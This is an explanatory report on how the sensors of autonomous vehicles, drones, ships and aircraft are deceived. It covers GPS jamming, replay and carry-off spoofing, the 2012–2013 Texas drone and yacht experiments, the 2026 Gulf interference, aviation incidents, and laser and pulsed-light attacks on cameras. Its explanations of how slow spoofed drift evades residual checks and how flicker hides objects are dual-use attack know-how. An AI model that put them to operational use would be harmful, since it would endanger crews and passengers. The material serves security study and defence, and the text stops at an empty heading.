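# Deceiving the Sensors of Autonomous Systems: GPS Spoofing, Blinded Cameras and Telling Accident from Attack

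## How do autonomous systems sense the world, and what can go wrong?

An autonomous system is a machine that steers itself, such as a driverless car, a drone flying a set route or a ship holding course with nobody at the helm. Its software gets information about the world only through sensors, and it acts on whatever they report. Sensor deception is any deliberate act that makes those sensors, or the software reading them, produce false results. A radio transmitter, lamp, loudspeaker or printed sticker may be enough. The attacker does not have to break into a computer, because the software can run exactly as its makers intended and still act on false data.

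A self-driving car carries most of the sensors covered in this report. The American robotaxi company Waymo (2024) lists 13 cameras, 4 lidar units and 6 radar units on its sixth-generation vehicle, with overlapping views out to 500 metres.

### What each sensor measures

A satellite navigation (GNSS) receiver works out its position by measuring time. GPS is the American system and Galileo the European one. Each satellite broadcasts its position and the time of sending, and the receiver records when the signal arrives. Radio waves travel at the speed of light, so the receiver can convert the delay into a distance. Its own clock is cheap and slightly off, so it has to solve for the clock error as well as its three position coordinates, which takes at least four satellites. A timing error of one millionth of a second on one signal changes the measured distance by about 300 metres.

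An inertial measurement unit, or IMU, needs no outside signal. Its accelerometers measure acceleration and its gyroscopes measure rates of turn. Software adds these up over time to get heading, then speed, then distance travelled, a method called dead reckoning. Errors add up too, so a constant error of 0.1 metres per second squared in the measured acceleration puts the position off by 5 metres after ten seconds and by 180 metres after a minute. According to ArduPilot's *Extended Kalman Filter Navigation Overview and Tuning*, a guide to a widely used open-source autopilot, a vehicle can go only a few seconds on inertial data alone before the errors grow too large.

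Cameras record the brightness and colour of light from each direction. They alone can read a street sign or tell a red light from a green one, but the image is flat, so software has to infer how far away things are. Lidar measures distance directly: it fires infrared laser pulses, times the echoes and builds a "point cloud", a three-dimensional scatter of the places where the pulses struck something. Automotive radar does something similar with radio waves. It sends out a tone of steadily changing frequency and compares the echo with what it is sending at that moment, and from the difference it works out both the range of an object and its speed. Radar copes well with fog and rain, as Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK*, explain, but gives a coarser picture than a camera or lidar. (SoK stands for "systematization of knowledge", a label for surveys in computer security, and two more surveys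 with that label appear below.)

All of these sensors can go wrong without an attack. Waymo (2026) names raindrops, road grime and ice as problems for the cameras on conventional cars, and says that it redesigned its lidar partly to avoid distorted point clouds near highly reflective signs. When the camera's view is poor, the company relies on lidar and radar to fill in. This redundancy works well against weather, because the fog that hides a pedestrian from the camera does not hide the pedestrian from the radar. It offers less protection against an attacker who can choose which sensors to disturb, and when.

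### From readings to steering

Several stages of software lie between the sensors and the steering. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a review of 121 papers on sensor attacks, describes one architecture common to self-driving cars, ground robots and drones. Localisation works out where the vehicle is. Perception works out what is around it, and in a car it also tracks each object over time. Prediction estimates where those objects will go, planning picks a path, and control turns the path into steering, braking and acceleration.

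Autonomous machines differ a good deal in how much they rely on each sensor. A robotaxi uses more than satellites to find its lane; Waymo, for example, matches live sensor data against detailed maps that it made beforehand. Drones often have simpler equipment and rely heavily on the satellite receiver and the IMU, which also keeps them upright. Zhang and colleagues note that the low-level controllers in PX4, another open-source autopilot, run about 400 times a second. A counterfeit satellite signal is therefore likely to matter more to a drone than to a robotaxi, and a disturbed gyroscope can bring a drone down quickly.

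Each stage assumes that the previous stage's output is correct, which Khan and colleagues call a trust assumption. A small error early on can therefore lead to a dangerous manoeuvre later. Zhang and colleagues describe an attacker who uses laser pulses to place a nonexistent car in the lidar data. Placing it within five metres of the victim, close enough to force an emergency stop, is difficult with modern lidar. But if the false car is farther away and moves steadily over many frames, the system tracks it like a real vehicle. The prediction stage then extends that track into the victim's path, and the planner brakes hard. Errors can also disappear along the way if another sensor outweighs them or the tracker drops an object that appears in only one frame.

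Current systems no longer divide the work so neatly. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a move from many specialised modules to a few large models, and Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a single learned component that merges camera, lidar and radar data over time. Zhang and colleagues left such designs out of their survey, so its findings may not fully apply to these newer systems. Waymo has also kept a separate validation layer, which checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law. This layer protects against bad plans, but it might well approve hard braking for a car that does not exist, because braking is sensible given the sensor data.

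### Sensor fusion and the residual

Sensor fusion means combining data from several sensors into one estimate of position or surroundings. For surroundings, engineers can merge the raw data before detecting objects (early fusion), or detect objects separately with each sensor and then match the resulting lists (late fusion). For position, they usually use a Kalman filter, which alternates between predicting and correcting. Real filters track many quantities at once, but the logic is easiest to follow with just one, such as distance along a straight road.

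The filter starts with a prediction. From the last estimate and the IMU data since then, it computes that the car should now be at 100 metres. Then a measurement arrives, and the satellite receiver puts the car at 104 metres. The difference between what a sensor reports and what the system's own model predicted is the residual (the autopilot manuals call it the "innovation"), and here it is 4 metres. The filter does not jump to the new reading. It moves part of the way, by a fraction called the gain:

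new estimate = prediction + gain × residual

With a gain of 0.1, the new estimate is 100 + 0.1 × 4 = 100.4 metres, and the cycle begins again from there.

The gain depends on how uncertain the prediction and the measurement are. If P is the variance of the prediction (the square of its typical error) and R is the variance of the measurement, the gain is P / (P + R). A prediction with a typical error of about 1 metre and a receiver with a typical error of about 3 metres give 1 / (1 + 9), which is the 0.1 used above. A receiver with a smaller assumed error would get a larger gain, so its measurements would change the estimate more. The gain also rises after a long stretch without a correction, because the prediction becomes more uncertain in the meantime.

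This arrangement is very good at smoothing out random errors, which keep changing direction, but it does much less against an error that stays in the same direction. Suppose the filter's first prediction is correct, the receiver reads 4 metres too far at every step, the gain stays at 0.1 and the IMU is perfect. The estimate is then off by 0.4 metres after one step, 0.76 after two and 2.6 after ten. The residual is the one number that might have revealed the problem, but it falls from 4 metres to 1.4 over those ten steps as the estimate gets worse.

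Autopilots discard a measurement when its residual, the difference between the measurement and its predicted value, is too large. This check has two weaknesses wherever the limit is set. First, it needs a trustworthy prediction, and there isn't one at start-up. According to PX4's documentation, the system cannot detect faulty satellite data while the vehicle is booting, so the operator has to notice a wrong position on the map. Second, a large residual shows that the measurement and the prediction disagree, but not which of them is wrong. PX4 uses IMU data, including gyroscope readings, only to make predictions, so a disturbed gyroscope has no residual of its own. Its error appears instead in the residual of another sensor, which may be working properly.

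### Four ways in

It helps to sort attacks by where they enter the chain from physical world to decision.

An attacker can prevent a sensor from getting a usable reading. Jamming overwhelms a radio signal with noise, and blinding overloads a camera or other optical sensor with light. Light-sensitive material can release only so much charge, so past a certain brightness the sensor's output stays at its maximum and carries no information. The vehicle loses the use of that sensor, but the loss is often easy to notice.

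Spoofing, by contrast, supplies a counterfeit signal that the receiver accepts as real. The sensor keeps producing readings that look normal but are false. Examples include forged satellite signals and laser pulses timed to look like lidar echoes. An attacker can use the false readings to steer a vehicle where they want it.

Other attacks exploit physical side effects in the hardware. A sensor's parts convert a physical quantity into a voltage and then into a number, but they also respond to inputs their designers did not intend. Sound at the right pitch makes the tiny vibrating structures inside a gyroscope resonate. Wires inside a device act as antennas and pick up electromagnetic interference, which the electronics then treat as part of the measurement. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, call such unintended responses "out-of-band", as opposed to the "in-band" response the sensor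 is designed to give. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen (2019), in *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses*, point out that cryptography can protect a number once it is digital, but nothing can authenticate the step in which a physical quantity becomes a voltage.

The last kind of attack leaves the sensor alone and changes the scene to mislead the software. An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model misinterprets it. An adversarial patch is a pattern printed or projected in the scene to produce the same effect. When the patch is a sticker on a stop sign, the camera records it accurately but the model misinterprets the image, so a test of the camera would find nothing wrong.

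Published surveys differ in which attacks they include and how they classify them. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen exclude jamming, the overpowering of GPS signals, and forged lidar echoes because those attacks arrive through the channel the sensor is designed to receive. Xiao and colleagues exclude adversarial examples and classify overload by bright light as an out-of-band effect, whereas this report classifies it as denial. The categories also overlap. Electromagnetic interference aimed at a lidar can falsify its point cloud or shut the unit down, so an attack's point of entry does not determine its effect.

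Attackers also differ in what they know. NIST (2025), the American standards institute, defines a white-box attack on a machine-learning system as one in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data and model architecture. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system's internals but may be able to submit inputs and observe the outputs. Gray-box attacks fall in between. NIST considers black-box attacks the most practical and treats white-box attacks mainly as a way to test a system against the worst case, so a high success rate in a white-box experiment does not predict success on the road. Attackers' knowledge of signals varies too. A radar spoofer may know the victim's waveform in advance or have to estimate it from observed transmissions. Xiao and colleagues report that most studies of attacks on sensor hardware assume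 an intermediate level of knowledge, in which the attacker has read the documentation or practised on an identical device.

### Faults, attacks and three questions

From here on, a fault is a wrong reading that no one intended, whether it comes from a broken part, the environment or stray interference. An attack is a wrong reading that someone caused on purpose. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, a standard reference published in 2004 by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, uses "fault" more broadly and counts malicious acts as one class of fault. Its definition of a fault as the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error is still useful, because people have to work out what caused an error in the system and can get it wrong.

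Machine learning systems can also make errors without an attack or a broken part. This can happen through distribution shift, when conditions in use differ from those in the training data. For example, a model trained mostly on dry streets may be used in snow. Waymo gives the example of a police officer directing traffic by hand at a crash scene, a situation far outside standard training data. Even if the sensors work perfectly, the model may misread the scene, much as it would misread an adversarial patch.

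Three separate questions therefore arise whenever a vehicle's data look strange. Is the reading wrong? What made it wrong? Did anyone intend it?

A residual is evidence of whether a reading is wrong, and that may be all a moving machine needs. PX4 uses one mechanism to protect against satellite signals that are "malicious or erroneous", which makes sense because the drone should stop using bad position data whatever the source.

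Finding the cause of a residual takes more evidence than detecting it. The 4-metre residual in the worked example could come from a signal that bounced off a building, a drifting accelerometer or a spoofer. *Differentiation Between Faults and Cyberattacks through Combined Analysis of Cyberspace Logs* (2026), which deals with small-scale energy systems, finds that methods relying on physical measurements do not separate faults from attacks accurately, and adds evidence from computer logs. Logs may help less with sensor deception, because the attacker often never enters the computer and leaves no intrusion to record. A capable adversary can also deliberately make the cause harder to find. *Dual Detection Framework for Faults and Integrity Attacks in Cyber-Physical Control Systems* (2025) notes that faults come from natural failure or wear, while attackers design false data to get past fault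 detectors.

Intent is harder still to establish, because even a complete physical explanation may not settle it. Suppose investigators trace a drone's loss of satellite navigation to a transmitter. Its owner may have wanted to bring down the drone, or may have been hiding a van from an employer's tracker, unaware of the drone. The transmitter may also have been defective. The drone's receiver could record the same noise in all three cases. Attribution, which means establishing where a disturbance came from, who caused it and whether they meant to, therefore depends heavily on evidence from outside the vehicle.

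## How does GPS spoofing work, and what harm has it done?

A satellite navigation receiver computes its position from signal delays, so an attacker who can change those delays can change the computed position. An error of only about 3.3 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) in one satellite's delay changes the measured distance to that satellite by a metre.

### From delays to a position

Every GPS satellite repeats its own code, a fixed pattern of radio pulses, on a precise schedule. The receiver generates a copy of the code and shifts it in time until it matches what the antenna is picking up. The shift that gives the best match is the signal's delay. The receiver then tracks the signal by continually testing whether a slightly earlier or later copy would match better, and adjusting to fit.

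The receiver's clock error adds the same amount to every distance it measures, and a simplified case shows how the receiver gets rid of it. Imagine a straight road running west to east, with one satellite far beyond the western end and another equally far beyond the eastern end. Call D the distance from either satellite to the middle of the road, x the receiver's distance east of the middle, and e the clock error converted into metres. The two measured distances are:

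west = D + x + e

east = D − x + e

Subtracting the second line from the first cancels e and gives x = (west − east) / 2. Adding the two lines gives e = (west + east) / 2 − D. Two satellites are enough here because there are only two unknowns, while a real receiver has to solve for four.

In the same equations, if both signals arrive a microsecond late, both measured distances grow by 300 metres, x stays the same and only the clock is wrong. To shift the computed position 300 metres east without disturbing the clock, a spoofer has to make the western signal arrive a microsecond late and the eastern one a microsecond early. An attacker who wants to choose the false position therefore needs to control the timing of each satellite's signal separately.

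### Why the signals are easy to overpower and imitate

GPS signals start out about as strong as a couple of light bulbs and travel more than 20,000 kilometres to reach the ground, according to Hunt's April 2026 CNN article, *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits*. Received power falls with the square of the distance. A transmitter 20 kilometres from a ship is a thousand times closer than the satellite, so with a similar antenna it needs only a millionth of the satellite's power for its signal to arrive equally strong. At ground level the satellite signal is weaker than the receiver's own electrical noise, and the receiver can pick it out only because it has the signal's code to compare against.

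GPS signals are weak, so they are easy to drown out. Civil signals are also easy to imitate, as Bhatti and Humphreys explain in *Hostile Control of Ships via False GPS Signals*. Unlike military signals, which are designed to be unpredictable, they are unencrypted, carry no proof of origin and have a full specification that anyone can read. Their navigation message, which includes the satellite's position, is also highly predictable. A forger can therefore produce a convincing signal without stealing any secret. Galileo has let users authenticate its data since 2025, but most receivers in service predate this feature.

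### Jamming, replay and the carry-off attack

Jamming requires none of this knowledge. Broadcasting noise in the satellites' frequency band is enough to stop a receiver from calculating its position, but the crew or autopilot usually gets a warning when this happens.

In a replay attack, the attacker receives genuine signals and retransmits them from another place or a little later. Encryption alone does not prevent this, because the attacker does not need to understand the code. It is hard to make a receiver report a chosen position this way, because all the signals pass through the same equipment and gain the same extra delay, which the receiver's equations treat as a clock error. Every receiver that locks on to the replayed signals therefore reports the position of the antenna that the attacker used to receive them, with the time slightly late.

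The carry-off attack gives much finer control. Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys (2012) describe in *Drone Hack* how their group at the University of Texas at Austin carried it out. The spoofer first receives the real signals and calculates what they look like at the target's antenna. It transmits counterfeits that line up with the real signals to within a few metres, at first too faintly to have any effect, then raises the power until they are slightly stronger. The receiver starts tracking the counterfeits because they are the stronger match. The spoofer then gradually shifts their timing, and the reported position drifts away from the true one with no gap or jump to reveal the attack. The attack is difficult because the attacker has to know the position of the target's antenna to within metres.

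Armed forces that want to spoof receivers across a whole region can skip the careful alignment. Ramsey Faragher, head of the Royal Institute of Navigation in London, explains their method in Yachting Monthly's *Navigating blind* (2026). Powerful jamming first makes receivers lose the real satellites and search for anything that resembles a satellite signal. They then find a counterfeit signal slightly stronger than the jamming. This method does leave a gap in reception, and often causes a large jump in position.

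### How a slow drift steers a ship

Suppose a ship's autopilot is holding a line due north, and a spoofer makes the reported position drift west at 0.5 metres per second. The autopilot steers slightly east to keep the reported position on the line. After ten minutes, the real ship is 300 metres east of the line, while the display shows it exactly on course.

At 15 knots, or about 7.7 metres per second, a ship needs to turn less than four degrees to move sideways at 0.5 metres per second. Such a drift would not surprise a navigator. Ships rarely measure ocean currents directly. As Bhatti and Humphreys explain, crews work out the current by comparing the position expected from compass and speed with the one that GPS reports. A spoofed drift therefore looks like a current, and the crew steers against it as they would against a real one.

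### The Texas experiments of 2012 and 2013

The drone test followed Iran's capture of an American surveillance drone in December 2011. An Iranian engineer said that Iran had spoofed the drone's GPS, a claim few outsiders could check. Shepard and colleagues thought it highly questionable, since the drone should have been using encrypted military signals, but how hard it would be to spoof a civilian drone remained an open question.

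On 19 June 2012, at the invitation of the US Department of Homeland Security, they tried it on their own drone at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. The drone was an unmodified model weighing about 4.5 kilograms, typical of those police forces were using. It hovered autonomously about 18 metres up, with the spoofer on a hilltop 620 metres away. The counterfeit signals captured the receiver immediately. When the signals then indicated a movement that had not happened, the flight controller flew the drone the opposite way to compensate.

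Spoofing also affected the drone's height, although its software took height from an altimeter and ignored the GPS figure. The altimeter gave only partial protection because the software used vertical speed from GPS to predict the next height, then used the altimeter to correct the prediction. In the last three captures, a false report that the drone was climbing was enough to make it descend sharply.

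Across these flights and others in Texas, the team gained short-term control of the drone in all three dimensions, but not enough to fly it. A safety pilot had to stand by to stop it from drifting away, because the autopilot could not hold a position with false GPS data. The person running the spoofer had to steer, which required knowing the drone's true position to within metres at every moment, how its controller would react and where it was meant to go. Shepard and colleagues concluded that it was easy to make a drone crash but hard to control it precisely.

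A year later, in June 2013, the group tested a ship, the *White Rose of Drachs*, a 65-metre yacht sailing from Monaco to Rhodes, with its captain's support. According to UT Austin, they began sending faint counterfeit signals from the upper deck towards the ship's GPS antennas about 30 miles off the Italian coast. Bhatti and Humphreys made the false position drift sideways at 0.5 metres per second until the ship was 200 metres off its track, then at 2 metres per second until it was 700 metres off, and then held it on a parallel course. The captain kept correcting so that the reported position stayed within 200 metres of the planned line. No alarm sounded. iTnews' *Students hijack luxury yacht with GPS spoofing* reported that the people on board could feel the ship turn and see the curve in its wake, while the electronic chart showed a straight line.

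Afterwards the researchers ran the recorded data through their own detector. About every four minutes, it checked the residual, here the difference between the GPS position and the one predicted from the compass and the ship's speed. Shorter intervals would have left too little change to stand out, and longer ones could have let the ship leave its safe corridor before the next check. The detector missed the slow stage entirely, and the ship was 200 metres off before any alarm. It caught the fast stage in time in four out of five runs, which differed only in when the checks began. For the worst case, Bhatti and Humphreys calculated that a ship had a nearly 90% chance of leaving a 200-metre corridor unnoticed. In a separate calculation for a ship with 7 kilometres of room, the chance was close to zero. Slow spoofing is therefore mainly a danger near harbours and shoals.

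The yacht experiment was easier than a real attack because the spoofer was on board. Its antenna received the genuine signals, so the team always knew the ship's true position and never had to follow it from a distance. The team showed that a crew's own corrections can take a ship where an attacker wants it, but not that someone on another vessel could do the same.

Bhatti and Humphreys cite a 1995 accident that shows how far a crew can follow a wrong position. Shortly after the cruise liner *Royal Majesty* left Bermuda for Boston, the cable to its GPS antenna came loose. The GPS unit switched to dead reckoning, nobody noticed, and the position error grew to 31 kilometres. Near Nantucket the crew mistook one buoy for another and disregarded the absence of a second. A lookout reported blue and white water ahead, and minutes later the ship ran aground. Shipbuilders responded by adding spare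 receivers and clearer warnings of signal loss. These help against a loose cable, but spoofing causes no apparent loss of signal and deceives the spare receiver along with the main one.

### Ships in the 2026 Iran war

Within 24 hours of the first American and Israeli strikes on Iran on 28 February 2026, interference had disrupted navigation on more than 1,100 commercial ships in the waters of Iran, Oman, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, according to Windward, a shipping intelligence firm. The ships' systems placed them at airports, at a nuclear power plant and on Iranian land, Hunt reported that March in *Ships and planes are vulnerable to GPS jamming*. Another firm, Lloyd's List Intelligence, logged 1,735 interference events, most lasting three to four hours, on 655 vessels by 3 March. Windward counted more than 1,650 affected vessels on 7 March, up 55% in a week, according to Shukla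 (2026) in *GPS Jamming Explained*.

The two firms evidently count different things, since one found more ships in a day than the other found in four. Both rely heavily on the Automatic Identification System (AIS), through which ships broadcast their position, course and speed by radio. Jamming or spoofing can corrupt AIS data, but some crews also falsify their own broadcasts, for instance to evade sanctions. The totals are therefore better evidence of the size of the disturbance than of how many ships were spoofed.

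This spoofing was much cruder than the attack on the yacht. On tracking maps, the affected ships appeared to move in perfect circles, which analysts call crop circles, or jump to a fixed point on land. A navigator who sees the ship at an airport knows the position is wrong, but the false data still do damage because other equipment keeps using them. AIS, which exists to prevent collisions, passes the ship's false position on to every vessel nearby. Some tankers turned back and others stopped broadcasting. Faragher told Hunt that worse could happen if a sailor fell overboard in a spoofed area, because the sailor's emergency beacon also gets its position from satellites and would very probably send rescuers to the wrong place.

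Armed forces on all sides use jamming and spoofing to throw off drones and missiles, and Faragher calls the method an "easy, straightforward shield" against drones. Commercial ships were not the target, but any civilian receiver within range picks up the same signals. The Swedish Transport Agency (Transportstyrelsen), in its airline newsletter *Nyhetsbrev flygbolag januari 2026* (2026), describes the effect on civil aviation as unintended spillover. Some aircraft systems report a position in Lima, Peru, and the agency judges that the spoofers deliberately chose such a remote place so that crews would recognise the spoofing. If that is right, at least some spoofers are trying to limit the harm they do to bystanders.

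Spillover also happens in peacetime, from a country's own forces or tests. On the night of 29 January 2026, seven ships approaching the port of Long Beach in California reported losing GPS. *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping* (Haley and Goward, 2026) shows the track of a container ship whose reported speed briefly passed 100 knots. According to the local harbour safety committee's minutes, the likely cause was a GPS test.

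A smaller share of spoofing is criminal. According to the engineer Zak Kassas, thieves used it to steal a million dollars' worth of tequila in a highway robbery, and illegal fishing fleets and oil smugglers use it to hide their locations (*GPS Jamming Can Be Solved With Existing Satcom Signals*).

The interference has spread well beyond the Gulf. Windward counted an average of 5,131 incidents a day worldwide in the third quarter of 2026, slightly more than in the second. The number of different vessels involved rose by 11.7% to 124,235, according to PortNews' *Danish university researcher urges seafarers to learn navigation without GPS* (2026).

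### Aircraft: false positions and terrain warnings

In April 2026 interference was affecting about 900 flights a day, according to Benoit Figuet, whose company SkAI Data Services tracks it. It is unclear whether this is an increase. RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, gives a range of 700 to 1,350 flights a day for 2024, which would mean no growth, but it also cites a finding by the airline association IATA that interference in 2025 was 193% above its 2023 level. Counts can differ even for a single event. On 9 November 2026 about 20 minutes of jamming over the North Sea disrupted satellite navigation on seven flights approaching Amsterdam. UA.News' *GPS interference over the Netherlands affected about 80 aircraft* (2026) gave that figure for the region, and Antena 3's *Incidente periculoase deasupra Mării Nordului* later reported 140. All seven landed safely, and nobody has confirmed the source of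 the jamming.

Airliners carry inertial navigation and can use ground-based radio beacons, so losing GPS rarely endangers them by itself. False GPS signals cause more trouble because many onboard systems use GPS data. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, lists symptoms including time shifts, mismatches between ground speed and airspeed, and errors in the combined inertial and satellite position. OPSGROUP's *New GPS spoofing incident shows how it works* describes a business jet over Turkey whose crew had switched off the GPS inputs as a precaution. When they briefly switched the inputs back on for one side of the cockpit, GPS showed the aircraft over Beirut, about 220 kilometres away.

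An aircraft's terrain warning system compares the aircraft's position with a stored map of the ground, so a false position can set off a "pull up" command at a safe height. An industry workgroup named spoofing's effect on this system as its greatest safety concern in a 2024 report available from ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency. The group found that the system does not work properly after spoofing, even once genuine GPS has returned. Crews who hear many false warnings may also become slower to obey a real one.

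### The approach to Bacău

A Romanian Dan Air flight seems to have produced a real warning in December 2025. The Airbus A319 left London Luton for Bacău on the evening of 1 December with 96 passengers and 5 crew. At 23:32 UTC, while it was cruising over central Romania, the crew received repeated alerts about both GPS receivers and the inertial reference systems, according to the Romanian investigators' preliminary report, quoted in DCNews' *Un avion de linie care a decolat din Londra*.

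At 23:45, during the descent, air traffic control told the crew that the position they were reporting differed from the radar position by about 3.5 nautical miles (6.5 kilometres). The cockpit instruments kept showing a plausible position, and the crew carried on. Deșteptarea's *Serious Incident Involving Dan Air Airbus A319 During Approach to Bacău* (2026) gives this timeline from the airline's own investigation. A notice from the French accident investigation bureau (BEA's *Serious incident to the Airbus A319 registered YR-URS operated by Dan Air*) cites the Romanian authorities as saying that the navigation system was indicating high accuracy while the aircraft was about 4 nautical miles to the right of the localizer, the radio beam that marks the line of the runway.

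By now the false position had put the aircraft on the wrong path, where it could not pick up the landing beams, and the crew tried to get back to them while descending. At 23:55 the terrain warning sounded. The crew broke off the approach and climbed to about 11,000 feet. Controllers guided them back by radar, and they landed at 00:20.

BEA lists "proximity to ground" among the features of the incident, so the warning was probably genuine. An aviation broker quoted by DCNews, who analysed the preliminary report, says that the aircraft was descending towards hills at about 1,500 feet per minute, below the minimum safe altitude for the area. If so, the spoofing at Bacău brought the aircraft to a place where the warning was needed, rather than deceiving the warning system.

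Dan Air's investigation found no permanent technical fault and named spoofing as the main trigger. The airline also listed fatigue, bad weather on an earlier flight, the stress of a check on the captain's performance, and confirmation bias. The aircraft seemed to be behaving normally, so the crew did not suspect that the position data were wrong. An airline has an interest in finding an outside cause, but the simultaneous alerts from both receivers and the mismatch with radar fit its account. The Romanian authority has not yet published its final report.

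### Accidents and their causes

GPS interference has played a part in at least one fatal crash, though it did not bring the aircraft down. On 25 December 2024, an Azerbaijan Airlines flight to Grozny in Russia lost GPS near its destination. Fog made it difficult to land using ground beacons, and the pilots turned back after two failed attempts. The aircraft then lost its main flight controls and crashed in Kazakhstan, killing 38 of the 67 people on board. Russian president Vladimir Putin later said that Russian missiles aimed at a Ukrainian drone had exploded near the aircraft. Figuet and Faragher both told Hunt that the flight would have landed, or very likely would have, without the interference.

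The cause of a medical plane's crash in New Mexico on 14 May 2026 is less clear. The US military was jamming GPS in the area and had warned pilots, according to WTOP News' *Military jamming disrupted a medical plane's GPS system before it crashed* (2026). When the plane's GPS failed, a controller gave the pilots headings and persuaded the military to stop. The pilots then said they could see the airport and would land visually, so controllers allowed the jamming to resume. Shortly afterwards the plane hit a mountainside, killing all four people on board. Pilots who can see a runway do not need GPS to reach it, and the retired airline captain John Cox told reporters there had to be "more to it than that". The National Transportation Safety Board expects to name a cause in 2027.

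Lists of harm from spoofing and jamming now regularly include two shipping accidents from 2025. The container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground in the Red Sea near Jeddah on 10 May. Kassas states as a fact that GPS jamming caused it, but names no investigation that found so. In June the oil tankers *Front Eagle* and *Adalynn* collided off the United Arab Emirates. Hunt reports only that interference "was thought to be a factor", and the operator of the *Front Eagle* called the collision a "navigational" incident, a term that does not specify the cause. Faragher attributes two groundings and one collision in 2025, presumably including these two accidents, to interference, and puts their total cost at close to $100 million.

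Both accidents certainly happened, and in a region where interference was common. But on a bad day interference affects hundreds of ships that neither collide nor run aground, so its presence does not prove that it caused either accident. Interference is also a more convincing explanation for the grounding than for the collision. A ship with a false position can hit a shoal that its radar does not detect, as the *Royal Majesty* did. Another tanker does show up on radar, and Bhatti and Humphreys point out that radar collision warnings do not depend on satellite navigation. To blame interference for the *Front Eagle* collision, an investigator would have to show that someone on the bridge, or the autopilot, was using a false position, and explain why radar and lookouts did not prevent the collision.

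## How are cameras, lidar, radar and motion sensors blinded or fooled?

A GPS spoofer can mislead every receiver for kilometres around, but an attacker normally has to aim at one vehicle from nearby to deceive its cameras, lidar, radar or gyroscopes. Attackers use light, radio waves or sound, and the hard part is usually delivering enough energy to a small target that may be moving.

### Why sensors respond to energy they were not built to measure

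A sensor starts with a transducer, the part that turns light, motion or sound into a voltage. An amplifier strengthens the voltage, a filter removes unwanted frequencies, and a converter samples the result at regular intervals to produce numbers. In their review of out-of-band vulnerabilities, Xiao and colleagues found weaknesses in all of these parts. Some are "out-of-range", where the energy is the kind the sensor is built to measure but is too strong or at the wrong frequency. Others are "cross-field", where a different kind of energy produces the reading. For instance, laser light can make a microphone record words that nobody spoke.

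A harmless response in one part of a sensor can become a serious error in the next. For example, sound can make a motion sensor vibrate thousands of times a second. The vibration averages out to zero, and the sensor's filter should remove most of it. But an overloaded amplifier may clip the peaks of the wave more than the troughs, which shifts the average and produces a steady false reading.

Sampling can have a similar effect, called aliasing. Suppose the converter takes 1,000 samples a second, and the filter has let through some of a vibration at 5,002 cycles a second. Between samples, the vibration completes five full cycles and a tiny part of a sixth, so each sample measures it slightly further along in its cycle. The samples then trace a slow wave of two cycles a second, which looks like real rocking. At exactly 5,000 cycles a second, every sample would fall at the same point in the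 cycle and the output would be constant. Wagon wheels in old films seem to turn slowly or stand still for the same reason.

Manufacturers often miss these responses because they mainly test how accurately a sensor measures its intended signal. Datasheets do not list its responses to anything else. Not every stray response is useful to an attacker, though. Xiao and colleagues suspect that the parts inside a microscopic motion sensor are too small to pick up ordinary radio interference. They also found no attack that used heat, which is hard to send over a distance and slow to take effect.

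### Cameras: bright light

Light blinds a camera when it is strong enough to saturate the sensor. Light from a lamp spreads out, so an attacker at twice the distance needs about four times the power. *Detecting and Identifying Optical Signal Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021) reports that an LED is useful only in the dark and within a few metres. The survey *Towards robust sensing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes early tests in which bursts of light from 50 centimetres away blinded a widely used camera system for up to six seconds. The method did not work beyond two metres. An infrared LED had no effect, but a laser pointed straight at the camera blinded it completely for about three seconds.

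A sudden burst of light blinds a camera partly because its automatic exposure has to readjust. This typically takes one to six seconds, and the vehicle cannot detect objects until it has finished. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers between 14 and 83 metres in that time.

Lasers reach much farther because their beams hardly spread. Xiao and colleagues list demonstrations from more than 10 metres, some with equipment costing under $100. However, keeping the beam on a distant lens usually takes a fixed mount, which makes the attack less portable. Köhler, Lovisotto and colleagues (2021) also note in *They See Me Rollin'* that in bright surroundings the laser often wipes out only one area of the image, and that such a large, sudden change is easy to detect.

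### Cameras: flickering light

Köhler and colleagues studied a subtler method that exploits the way most cameras record an image. Their sensors expose and read it one row after another, an arrangement called a rolling shutter. A brief laser flash brightens only the rows that are exposed at that moment and leaves a horizontal stripe. Two simple relations describe the pattern:

stripes per frame = flashes per second / frames per second

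rows per stripe ≈ (exposure time + flash time) / delay between rows

A laser flashing 120 times a second puts four stripes on each frame of a camera that records 30 frames a second. The stripes get thicker in dim light because the camera exposes each row for longer.

The team produced such stripes on seven cameras. In a wider test, which partly simulated the attack on existing driving and surveillance videos, the stripes hid up to 75% of the objects that detection software had found. Stripes do more damage than an even glare because the software relies on fine detail such as edges. But the attacker cannot see the camera's output, so the stripes land at random heights and the attacker cannot target one pedestrian or sign.

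A global shutter exposes all rows at once, which prevents the stripes but not ordinary blinding. Cheap cameras lack one because it costs more. Xiao and colleagues also list reading the rows in random order as a defence.

Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Attack*, found another weakness in timing. Many cameras take several exposures in quick succession, short ones for bright areas and long ones for dark areas, and merge them into one high dynamic range (HDR) image. The merging relies on steady lighting across the exposures. Pulsed light reaches some exposures more than others, which can make the merged image darker than it would be without the attack, even though the attacker only adds light.

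The effects varied widely across the eight cameras tested. Extreme darkening affected half the frames on an iPhone 16 Pro and about a third on a Wyze home security camera. On the Wyze, the timing of the light mattered as well as its brightness. Pulsed light triggered the camera's built-in response to poor visibility in all ten trials, while steady light and randomly timed flashes never did.

Domeke and colleagues also tried the attack on openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, in a stationary outdoor test. The area around a traffic cone darkened severely in 23% of frames, and the display showed neither a clear path nor a blocked one. They do not say which part of the software failed. In their simulations, the attack worked best at night, at short range and with the light aimed almost straight at the camera. Sensors that capture all the exposures at once avoid the problem. For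 other cameras, the team wrote software that discards any exposure that doesn't match the rest. In a night-time test, this cut the typical brightness error from 60% to 13%, but the test used the researchers' own image-merging software, not a commercial camera's.

### Cameras: projected images and sound

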